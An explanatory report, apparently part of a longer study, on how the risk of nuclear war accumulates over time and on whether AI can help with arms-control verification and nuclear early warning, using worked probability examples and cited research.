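
### When the rate falls

In the examples so far, the danger itself stayed the same and only beliefs about it changed. If the danger falls, the long-run total can be small. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.25 per cent and halves every 50 years. The chance of a nuclear war ever happening is then only about 17 per cent, and about 13 percentage points of that come in the first century.

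This is because each year's risk is a fixed fraction of the previous year's, here 98.6 per cent. An endless future with this falling risk is as dangerous as 73 years at the first year's risk, by the method in *Survival Strategies* (2008).

How fast the rate falls matters as much as where it starts. The total would be just over half either if the rate halved only every 200 years, or if it started at 1 per cent and halved every 50 years. In an early analysis, *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) found that a constant proportional reduction keeps the eventual probability below 1, whatever the starting rate. But if the reductions themselves shrink steadily, the eventual probability returns to 1.

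The general condition is about a sum. Write *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on for the risk in each future year, all of them below 1. The chance that war never comes is:

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × (1 − *h*₃) × …

This product stays above zero only if the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … is finite.

War can be certain to happen eventually even if the yearly risk falls toward zero. Suppose the risk halves each time the elapsed time doubles, so that it is half as high after 200 years as after 100, and half as high again after 400. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the sum of the yearly risks, so the sum grows without limit and war is eventually certain.

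The learning model's estimates fall in this way. Uncertainty about a constant rate therefore delays the expected date of a war, possibly by a very long time, but a war is still expected eventually. With *a* at 0.2, the chance of peace would still be 38 per cent after 10,000 years.

The condition also fails if a small constant risk remains. If the yearly rate kept halving but a constant 0.01 per cent were added to it, the total risk would be about 25 per cent over a thousand years, instead of 17, and 100 per cent over all time. A thousand years could therefore be reasonably safe even with some constant risk, but permanent safety would require eliminating every constant source of it.

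### When the rate rises or jumps

The yearly risk of nuclear war could rise instead of falling. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a different danger, in which any of a growing number of groups could use a biological weapon that ends civilisation. If the median survival time would be 600 years with a constant number of groups, it drops to about 190 years when the number grows by 1 per cent a year. If the yearly risk of nuclear war started at 0.25 per cent and grew at the same rate, the cumulative chance of a war would reach 50 per cent after about 133 years, compared with 277 years if the risk stayed constant.

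Sudden jumps in risk are more plausible than steady growth, because new rivalries and weapons tend to appear suddenly. A long decline in risk is of little use if each new generation of weapons can reverse it. Suppose the annual risk is usually 0.02 per cent, the level needed for a 90 per cent chance of 500 safe years. Once a century, a new rivalry or weapon raises it to 1 per cent for 25 years. The risk is then very low three-quarters of the time, but the chance of a nuclear war within 500 years is 74 per cent, slightly higher than at a constant annual risk of 0.25 per cent.

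Several such changes are under way. Bunn lists weapons that can attack satellites, cyberattacks with no agreed threshold for escalation, and missile defences that could set off an unrestrained arms race. He also thinks the recent wars against Iran have made it more likely that Iran will have nuclear weapons in ten years.

Another problem with projections this long is that the world they describe may not last. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament to estimate a roughly 0.2 per cent chance each year that explosive economic growth or a catastrophe will change the world beyond recognition. At that rate, there are even odds that the world will still look mostly like today's in 350 years. Since 2022, AI has advanced quickly enough to make 0.2 per cent look low. The thousand-year column in the first table is better read as a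 measure of how dangerous present arrangements are than as a prediction about the year 3026.

### Is nuclear war inevitable?

Many writers assume that a lasting risk of war makes war certain. The Canberra Commission, an international panel on nuclear disarmament, wrote in 1996 that the idea that nuclear weapons could be "retained in perpetuity and never used – accidentally or by decision – defies credibility". Persbo (2024) quotes this in *Atomic Horizons* and compares the risk with everyday dangers, in which "your luck will run out" sooner or later. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, disagreed and expected the United States to depend on deterrence "more or less in perpetuity".

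Rendall (2022) writes in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is "all but inevitable, given long enough". He argues that this holds even for risks that people cause and can partly control. For example, a city with ten murders a year will almost certainly have another murder within the decade unless something drastic changes.

War can remain unlikely over the long run even if the annual risk never reaches zero. If the risk starts at 0.25 per cent and halves every 50 years, there is an 83 per cent chance that war never comes. Rendall cites Avenhaus and colleagues to support the general rule that any lasting risk eventually makes war nearly certain, but their result for steadily falling risks contradicts it. Scouras makes the narrower claim that even a very low annual likelihood leads to near certainty if it is "nondecreasing".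 The same is true of a risk that falls but never goes below some fixed level above zero.

Rendall's narrower claim, that war is coming if states carry on as they are, survives this objection, but it does not specify when. He thinks the annual risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. The midpoint between those, in powers of ten, is one in 10,000, and at that rate the chance of a war within 500 years is only 5 per cent. He accepts that if the risk is low enough, the problem might be solved before a war breaks out, but given the Cold War record, he doubts that the world has thousands of years.

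He is more persuasive about why the risk might not fall by itself. At 0.25 per cent a year, a leader with a four-year term faces about a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war in office. The benefits of deterrence, such as status and perhaps fewer conventional wars, are immediate, while most of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Each generation could therefore decide that keeping the weapons is worthwhile, including the generation in which the war happens. The arithmetic does not show whether policy can break this pattern.

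### After the first war

The chance of at least one war is a poor guide to the chance of extinction, because nearly every nuclear war that anyone has modelled would leave survivors. They could rebuild their arsenals and fight again. If the yearly risk always returned to 0.25 per cent after each war, a thousand years would bring two or three wars on average, with a 46 per cent chance of at least three.

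After a war, the rate would probably not return to the same level. Survivors might be too poor to build nuclear weapons for generations, or horrified enough to give them up. They might also be more violent and have weaker governments. A war would certainly change a careful observer's estimate of the risk. On the formula above, with *a* at 0.2, a war tomorrow would raise the estimated annual risk from 0.25 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

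The chance of permanent ruin builds up much more slowly. If Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000 for the coming century held for every later century, the chance would reach 1 per cent after a thousand years and 50 per cent after about 69,000 years. Over a thousand years, the median expert's rate gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one war that kills 10 million people. A civilisation could therefore suffer repeated nuclear wars and still have a long future.

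### What lasting risk does to the value of the future

Some philosophers think that preventing extinction matters far more than almost anything else, because the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high and lasting risk of extinction weakens this case. If humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, saving it from one danger does not prolong its survival by much.

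In his basic model, each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of all future centuries is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and of nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people can remove this century's risk but not the risk in later centuries. They gain an extra chance *r* of surviving this century. Survival is worth this century plus everything after it, or *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives *v*, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Even a 10 per cent cut in the risk for every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century when *r* is 20 per cent.

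Not knowing *r* changes the expected value of the future, but not the value of removing this century's risk. If *r* is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the future is worth about 500 centuries on average, almost entirely because of the 0.1 per cent case. Removing this century's risk is worth one century in either case.

The main escape from this accumulating risk is what Thorstad calls the time of perils, in which risk is high now but soon drops to a very low level and stays there. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries at 20 per cent risk per century, and the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human survival. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably not survive until the safe period.

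The risk in later centuries has to be extremely low for the future to be as long as some philosophers hope. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) considers a billion more years on Earth. The risk has to be under about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will lower the risk that far. He sets aside the possibility that AI could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks.

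Applied to nuclear war alone, his model gives a small number. If nuclear weapons carry an existential risk of 0.1 per cent this century and all dangers together carry 20 per cent in every century, then eliminating this century's nuclear risk is worth 0.1/20 of a century, or six months of human life. Six months for all of humanity is still a significant benefit, but it is far from astronomical.

The model covers only extinction, but most of the expected harm from nuclear war over the next few centuries comes from wars that humanity would survive. The deaths in those wars are a reason to prevent them no matter how long humanity lasts.

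## Can AI tools check that nuclear agreements are kept?

Agreements to limit weapons are one way to keep the yearly risk of nuclear war falling. But a government will limit its own forces only if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. This checking is called verification. Panda argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that it prevents worst-case planning when it is done well. Verification has to reveal any cheating large enough to matter before the cheater can benefit, but it doesn't have to find every hidden warhead.

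### What inspectors did

New START, the expired treaty between the United States and Russia, combined several kinds of checks, which Morić and Korda (2025) describe in *Inspections without Inspectors*. Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and locations. Each side also sent a notice whenever one moved to another base or changed status. Each item carried a unique identifier.

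Each side could then make up to 18 visits a year to check the lists. On ten of these, inspectors chose a missile at an active base. The hosts uncovered its front end, where the warheads sit under a shroud, and the inspectors counted the bumps to check the number declared for that missile. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The other eight visits were to places supposed to have no deployed weapons.

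The system had gaps. Inspectors could not enter warhead stores. After inspectors announced a visit, the hosts had an hour to lock down the base, which was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers away. Between visits, both sides relied on satellites and other intelligence, and each promised not to interfere with the other's.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons do not secretly make them. Its inspectors measure material and watch equipment at declared sites. To find secret sites, they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information, and then investigate the suspected sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

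### Replacing visits with satellites

Russia no longer accepts regular inspections, so Morić and Korda propose a temporary agreement without them. Both countries would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data, and each would help the other's satellites to see its weapons. The SALT II treaty of 1979 is a partial precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but both superpowers kept to its terms until 1986 and monitored each other mainly by satellite and other intelligence.

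| Weapons | What satellites can see | What the owner would do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Construction, and the cranes and trucks that load a missile | Open the silo doors that the other side chooses, at an agreed time |
| Mobile missiles | Launchers parked in the open at their bases | Mark the launchers and display them when they are not on patrol |
| Submarines | Submarines in port | Open missile hatches in port, and give notice before leaving an underground base |
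| Bombers | Aircraft on airfields, often including their type | Paint codes on them that a satellite can read |
| Warheads on missiles | The cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere | Uncover the front of a chosen missile as a satellite passes |
| Warheads in storage | Vehicle tracks and building work, but not the warheads | Ban undeclared traffic, and lay sand or chains across the roads to show any movement |

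Missile silos are the easiest to find. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and silos look much the same in every country. In 2021 private analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China in two months. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass overhead more often than that to be sure of seeing it.

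It is harder to tell whether an open silo contains a missile. The sharpest widely sold satellite images show details about 30 centimetres across, which may not be enough. American spy satellites can capture details of 10 centimetres or less, as President Trump revealed in 2019 when he tweeted a secret picture of a failed Iranian launch.

Remote checks are also less disruptive than visits, so states could agree to more of them. Suppose a country with 400 missiles secretly puts extra warheads on 40. Ten checks, each of one missile chosen at random, have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the 40, and thirty checks have a 96 per cent chance.

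A satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a decoy of the same shape, but displaying decoys would only make a state's total look larger, so the count would still set an upper limit. Stored warheads are a more serious problem. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, and says it keeps them in central storage. Satellites do not watch these sites continuously, so Russia could move a few warheads without anyone noticing.

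Morić and Korda suggest that cooperation could make satellites as informative as New START's inspections, but accept that satellites would at first be less likely to detect cheating. The evidence so far supports this caution. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended the treaty, the US government was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits. This is good evidence that satellites and other intelligence can rule out a large buildup, but not a small one.

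### Where image recognition helps

AI is most useful for routine monitoring, because people can't look closely at every base every day. Morić and Korda illustrate this with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Software finds the aircraft in each image, sorts them by type and counts them. When the sky clears, the software points a sharper optical camera at the bombers to read their codes, and human inspectors compare the codes with the declared list.

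Software can also compare two radar images of the same ground taken at different times. A truck driving over the ground between the two images changes the radar echoes, even when its tracks are invisible in an ordinary photograph. A program could make this comparison around every warhead store and alert an analyst to unexpected traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses series of radar images to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites.

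Armed forces have used image recognition for years. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. Maven's main purpose was to find and label objects. But according to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), American intelligence agencies still rely mainly on human analysts to interpret images.

### A thousand sites and one violation

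Even accurate software will produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a program checks 1,000 sites, one of which is breaking the agreement. If it has a 90 per cent chance of flagging that site and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each innocent one, it will flag about ten innocent sites on average.

- **Expected flags from the real violation:** 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- **Expected flags from innocent sites:** 999 × 0.01 = 9.99
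- **Chance that a given flag is real:** 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.99) = 8.3 per cent

A government that made an accusation after every flag would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The program is still valuable because it narrows 1,000 sites to about 11. Analysts then have to find out which flags have an innocent explanation, such as declared maintenance, and can order sharper images or use a different kind of sensor to do so. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, a site flagged by both has an 89 per cent chance of being in violation. However, requiring both flags means missing a real violation 19 per cent of the time.

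If doubts remain, the next step is to ask the other government to explain. Morić and Korda observe that inspections rarely uncovered direct violations, and that refusing to explain something is a better sign of cheating. But officials can't ask about everything. If the program scanned all 1,000 sites every month, it would flag innocent ones about 120 times a year, far more than the number of inspections New START allowed.

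A positive result is much more reliable when a test is used only on a short list of suspects. According to *A shoebox-sized satellite could expose hidden nuclear weapons in space* (Conover 2026), there has never been a good way to check compliance with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Areg Danagoulian of MIT has proposed a small satellite that would examine suspicious spacecraft for signs of nuclear material. MIT News' *New satellite system could detect nukes in space* puts its accuracy at 99 per cent. If one suspect in ten carried a weapon, and the sensor was right 99 per cent of the time about both armed and unarmed spacecraft, a positive result would be correct about 92 per cent of the time.

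### Listening for nuclear tests

Nuclear test monitoring already combines software with human review. Stations around the world record vibrations in the ground, and a program groups signals that seem to come from the same event. Experts then review the resulting list of events. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) examines data in which experts rejected more than 58 per cent of the program's events.

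That paper proposes a way to score events using experts' knowledge, including what they infer from stations that recorded nothing. If distant stations seem to have detected a small explosion but the nearest ones did not, the event probably never happened. Because the score measures how well an event fits what experts expect, a reviewer can see why an event scored low.

Once monitors confirm an event, they have to work out what caused it. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) compares seven machine-learning algorithms for sorting seismic recordings into seven classes, including nuclear explosions, chemical explosions, collapses and several kinds of earthquake.

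Compliance is hardest to check when nuclear tests are very small. Since 2019, American reports have raised concerns that Russia and China may be conducting such tests. Rodgers and Horschig (2026) point out in *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world* that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear test. Governments disagree about whether an experiment may release any energy from fission. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies machine learning to gamma rays measured after an experiment to estimate how much fission took place. Gamma rays do not travel far through rock, so a state would have to let monitors bring a detector close to its test site. Even an exact measurement could not show whether a state had broken a rule that governments interpret differently. Rodgers and Horschig therefore want the five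 permanent members of the UN Security Council to agree on a definition first.

Disagreement over inspectors' access has blocked a test ban before. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), American and Soviet positions on a complete ban in early 1963 differed only in how many inspections to allow each year. The two countries failed to agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

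### Proving that an object is a warhead

Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals would require states to dismantle warheads in front of inspectors. A state could cheat by dismantling fakes and hiding the real ones. But inspectors who examined a real warhead closely might learn how to build one or defend against it. A good method for confirming warheads therefore has to accept real ones, reject fakes and reveal nothing secret. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks has kept methods for confirming warheads out of practical use for more than fifty years.

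Older methods measured a few properties, such as the mass of plutonium and the proportions of its isotopes. Newer ones compare the object with a template, a warhead that the inspectors already believe is real. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that works like photography:

1. The hosts prepare two films in secret, each already carrying a negative image of the template, and seal them in boxes.
2. The inspectors decide which box goes behind the template and which goes behind the object they are testing.
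3. Radiation passes through each object and adds a positive image to the negative.
4. If the objects match, both films turn an even grey. The inspectors learn that the objects match and nothing else.

To pass off a fake, the hosts would have to prepare one film to match it, and half the time the inspectors would put that film behind the wrong object. If the inspectors repeated the test ten times with new films, the fake would have about one chance in a thousand of passing every time.

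*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the main parts of this method using neutrons and non-electronic detectors, so no circuit could secretly store an image. A fake with the right shape but the wrong isotopes might still pass some tests, so *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tested a method that also responds to isotopes. All template methods fail if the template is a fake.

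Methods for checking warheads depend much more on physics and cryptography than on AI. In one proposal, cited in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a neural network would evaluate a warhead from encrypted measurements without anyone decrypting them. Cryptography could also help with stored warheads. A state could hand over an encrypted list of all its warheads and unlock only the entries that inspectors chose to check. It could not change an entry later without the other side noticing. But encryption can't show whether the state left a warhead off the list.

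### Can a rival fool the software, or refuse to believe it?

AI usually learns from many examples, and there are few confirmed treaty violations to learn from. This is a bigger problem for a program that has to recognise cheating than for one that learns what a site normally looks like and reports changes. Normal activity provides plenty of data, and people can still decide what each change means. But a site can change for many harmless reasons, which leads to more false alarms.

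Deliberate deception is more worrying than the random errors assumed in the earlier calculation. Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) examines ways to attack the AI that analyses satellite images. A state that knew how the software worked could arrange for it to miss the state's one real violation, and repeating the scan would not help. Fake evidence is also getting easier to make. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists warned about a Google feature that can produce false satellite images.

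The best protection against deception is to use several sources that a cheater would have to fool in different ways. China covered some new silos with inflatable domes, partly to hide them from satellites. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists still found them with the help of a video on Chinese state television. Large deceptions need more buildings, vehicles and people than small ones, so they are harder to hide.

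A rival has no reason to accept an accusation based on an AI program whose reasoning it can't follow, especially if its opponent built the program. Governments can mostly avoid this problem by using AI only to decide where to look. They can then present as evidence a photograph or seismic recording that the other side's experts can examine. Commercial satellite images are useful here because a government can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

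### When monitoring helps an attacker

The most serious obstacle would remain even if the software were perfect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the monitoring needed to show that a state is keeping an agreement often reveals how to attack it. They make the argument with a model in which one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. If we ignore the lower weight that states give to the future, secret arming is not worth trying when:

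[λ + *t*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is everything the agreement saves the two sides, which is the most a state could lose by breaking it. *G* is what the state would gain by arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm.

Suppose *S* is 5, *G* is 20 and *k* is 0.5. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitors need at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting it. A state that can arm faster is more likely to succeed, and if its chance of success is 20 per cent, monitors need at least a 63 per cent chance of detecting the attempt.

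In the model, monitoring also has an upper limit. Above it, the monitoring state learns so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the minimum level of monitoring is higher than this limit, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. Washington took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Saddam feared, with good reason, that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, since the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams. The United States invaded in 2003 to end programmes that no longer existed.

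Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not agree to limit armies or air forces. Checking such limits would have required inspections, and Britain did not want anyone to see how weak its forces had become.

### Could AI reveal only the agreed fact?

AI could make agreements easier to reach by improving what states can see without each other's help. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites did this during the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later because satellites had become good enough to count silos. Better image analysis could similarly help states monitor bombers or missile factories.

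AI could also act as a filter. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban one class of missile without exposing others made in the same factory. American negotiators proposed a sensor at the gate that would show only whether a missile was of the banned type. This helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. An AI system could do the same with richer data, by examining a full video or radiation reading inside a sealed box and reporting only "allowed" or "banned".

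Both sides would have to trust the box. The host would worry that it was secretly recording, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it to show "allowed". Coe and Vaynman see the same difficulty with neutral human monitors, who are effective only if both sides believe they are honest and competent. Software has one advantage over a human monitor: both governments can examine the code and test copies before they agree to use it. But a large neural network is hard to check for hidden behaviour, so a simple sensor may be easier to accept.

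Filtering works best for objects in a known place, such as a factory gate or a dismantling hall. It works much less well when revealing the fact to be verified is dangerous. Mobile missiles, like submarines, are safe only while hidden, and software that can find them for a count can also find them for an attack. Morić and Korda try to limit this danger by having launchers show their markings only at their bases and hide them on patrol. That protects the missiles on patrol only if the other side doesn't use its satellites to follow them. Filtering can't prevent this, because it doesn't control what a state does with its own images.

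AI could therefore help most with agreements on things that are large, slow to build or confined to known places, and least with agreements on hidden stores of warheads. It can't make governments want an agreement, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides do not currently seem open to one even in principle.

Detecting a violation also does not, by itself, stop it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring deters cheating only because the other state responds by ending the agreement, arming or attacking. If that state is too weak or too frightened of war to respond, the cheater loses nothing by being caught.

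## Would AI make nuclear warning and retaliation safer?

Officers watching for a missile attack have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. Faulty parts, test data, sunlight and an undelivered letter have all caused false alarms, and each time people found the mistake before anyone fired. AI could find such mistakes sooner, but it could also make new ones and help a state find the hidden weapons that its rival needs for retaliation.

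### From the sensor to the leader

AI could help at each stage of nuclear warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Computers use these signals to track the missile. Officers then judge whether it is part of an attack and, if they think so, brief the leader who can order retaliation. American warning systems already automate part of the detection and tracking, but people still interpret the results (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026).

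| Stage | What AI could do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Spot odd readings that suggest a broken sensor | Whether an odd reading is a fault or a new kind of attack |
| Track | Judge from speed, shape, altitude and heat whether an object is a missile | What the missile carries |
| Combined picture | Compare satellites, radars and other intelligence | Why someone launched it |
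| Decision | Give the leader the evidence sooner | Whether to retaliate |

Some of this work is under way. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections that analysts might miss.

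Software that checks for faults would probably have caught the random digits that caused the false alarms of June 1980. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 would have been harder to identify as harmless, because it was a real rocket, and a program without Norway's letter announcing the launch would have had no more information than the radar operators did.

Combining sensors helps only if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose satellites wrongly show an attack ten times a year, and radars wrongly confirm one in every hundred of these false alarms. Both will show the same false attack about once every ten years. If a single program processes both kinds of data, and in one of every twenty false alarms it misreads both in the same way, a false attack will seem to have two sources about once every two years. In 1980 NORAD's officers could dismiss the false attack because their satellites and radars did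 not depend on the faulty computer. A system that merges the data into one picture could remove that protection unless officers can still see each sensor's own data.

Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. American officers took almost six minutes to dismiss the false attack of November 1979. If software could do the same job in two, a president facing a real attack would gain almost four minutes to think. But armed forces often want speed to gain an advantage over their rivals. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their command systems, and the Pentagon calls the goal a "decision advantage", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). If each side uses its extra speed to act sooner, all of them will have less time to decide.

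Outsiders may not learn how far governments have brought AI into nuclear command. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked forecasters with proven records how likely the United States and China each were to make a neural network an essential part of nuclear command by 2028, with public evidence of it by 2038. The median answers were 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. China's figure was lower because the forecasters expected less public evidence, although they thought China was more likely to adopt the technology, since it has fewer old systems to replace. One forecaster gave China a 70 per cent chance of adopting it but only a 15 per cent chance that the public would find out. The group expected the first uses to be modest, such as cleaning up noisy signals or planning missile trajectories, with older software running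 alongside as a check.

### Most alarms would still be false

Suppose a warning system gives a serious false alarm once in ten years and would detect any real attack. Let the chance of an attack be 0.25 per cent a year, which is the median expert's rate for a nuclear catastrophe anywhere in the world. (The rate for an attack on any one country must be lower.) If *a* is the yearly chance of attack and *f* is the yearly rate of false alarms, then:

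*chance that an alarm is real* = *a* / (*a* + *f*) = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.1) = 2.4 per cent

Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms to one every hundred years. The chance that an alarm is real rises to 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01), or 20 per cent. Four alarms in five are still false, but operators have far more reason to believe each one.

The answer also depends heavily on politics. The table applies the same formula to the earlier example, in which one year in 50 is a crisis year and the chance of war is 10 per cent in a crisis year and 0.05 per cent in a calm one.

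| False alarms | Alarm is real: calm year | Alarm is real: average | Alarm is real: crisis year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 0.5% | 2.4% | 50% |
| Once in 100 years | 4.8% | 20% | 91% |

In a calm year, officers should be almost certain that an alarm is false, even if it comes from a very good system. In a crisis, they would find the same alarm convincing, and a false alarm would be most dangerous then.

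Making false alarms rarer could do little to prevent mistaken launches, because leaders may become readier to act on the alarms that remain. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. If a leader would act on one false alarm in 1,000, one false alarm every ten years gives a risk of one in 10,000 a year. If false alarms become ten times rarer but leaders become ten times more likely to act on them, the risk does not change. For leaders who judged alarms by the odds, the probability that an average alarm was real would rise about eightfold, from 2.4 to 20 per cent. If their readiness to launch rose by the same factor, the tenfold improvement in the software would reduce mistaken launches by less than a fifth.

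The calculation also assumes that the system never misses an attack. Any filter that rejects more false signals will sometimes reject a true one. A government can accept that risk and use a strict filter if its submarines can retaliate later. If it depends on launching before its silos are hit, it will want a looser filter and will get more false alarms.

### Why people trust the software too much

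Automation bias is the tendency to trust what a machine reports over one's own judgement. The Arms Control Association warns that leaders under stress are especially prone to it, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the American armed forces. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources. According to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence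 Error* (2026) reports that officials found the error shortly before the operation.

Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have taken many further steps, starting with a fight over one ship, and somebody did check the report in time. But no machine acted on its own. An analyst used AI to write the report, and people read it and planned the raid.

On 28 February 2026, an American strike mistakenly hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military was using AI to choose targets much faster than before and had missed a note that this one was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, blamed people, saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.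 He also said targeting had withered as a career for two decades. Software that does most of a job can hide how few people are left who could do it without help.

This problem is extreme in nuclear warning. Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the satellite alarm of 1983, had reasons to doubt what the computer showed. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it. But a system that is often wrong is also dangerous, because officers may learn to ignore it, as the American defence secretary feared after the false alarms of 1980.

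No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so there are no data from such an attack to train or test warning software on. Without them, officers cannot know how often the software would fail, which they need to know to judge how far to trust it. Engineers have plenty of data on missile launches from tests, space programmes and recent wars, so software can learn to recognise a missile. But it can learn what a nuclear attack looks like only from simulations, which reflect what their designers expected an enemy to do.

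Experience will not settle the matter quickly either. A new system would have to run for about 300 years without a false alarm before its record alone could show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it averages no more than one a century. Engineers can test the software sooner by replaying old data, but the dangerous errors are likely to come from combinations of events that have not happened yet.

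### When the information is accurate

Even perfect information might not lead to good decisions. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything, recommending a strike or intending harm. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), they describe warnings, images and reports arriving faster than people can digest them, and leaders who already struggled to grasp what a nuclear war would mean.

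Slovic and Lin's main concern is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a war with Iran. The United States could win the war on the ground, or it could end it sooner, with no more American deaths, by launching a nuclear strike on a city.

| What participants saw | Support for a nuclear strike |
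|---|---|
| Only a strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| Only a strike that kills 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| Both strikes side by side | 40% for one or the other, 5.1% for the larger |

People shown only one strike supported it about as much when it killed twenty times as many people. Among people shown both, the larger strike was very unpopular, but the smaller one looked moderate by comparison, so support for using some nuclear weapon rose.

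The experiment shows that the options people are given can affect what they choose. But its participants were ordinary adults with no time pressure, and it did not involve AI, so it cannot show how a president would respond to a computer's advice. The Arms Control Association expects commanders to receive menus of responses generated by algorithms, which may leave out more creative solutions. A program that added a very destructive option for completeness could make a smaller nuclear strike more attractive, even if all the information it provided was accurate.

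Leaders have other weaknesses that more data could make worse. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, discusses four:

- **Overconfidence** in one's own judgement or strength.
- **The planning fallacy,** which makes people underestimate how long a plan will take and what it will cost.
- **The illusion of validity,** in which a judgement feels certain because the evidence fits together neatly, even if that evidence is a poor guide.
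- **The prominence effect,** in which one goal, such as saving troops, crowds out all the others.

An AI system that turns scattered reports into a coherent account could strengthen the illusion of validity in particular. McDermott thinks these biases matter most in newer nuclear powers whose leaders face few checks from institutions or public opinion.

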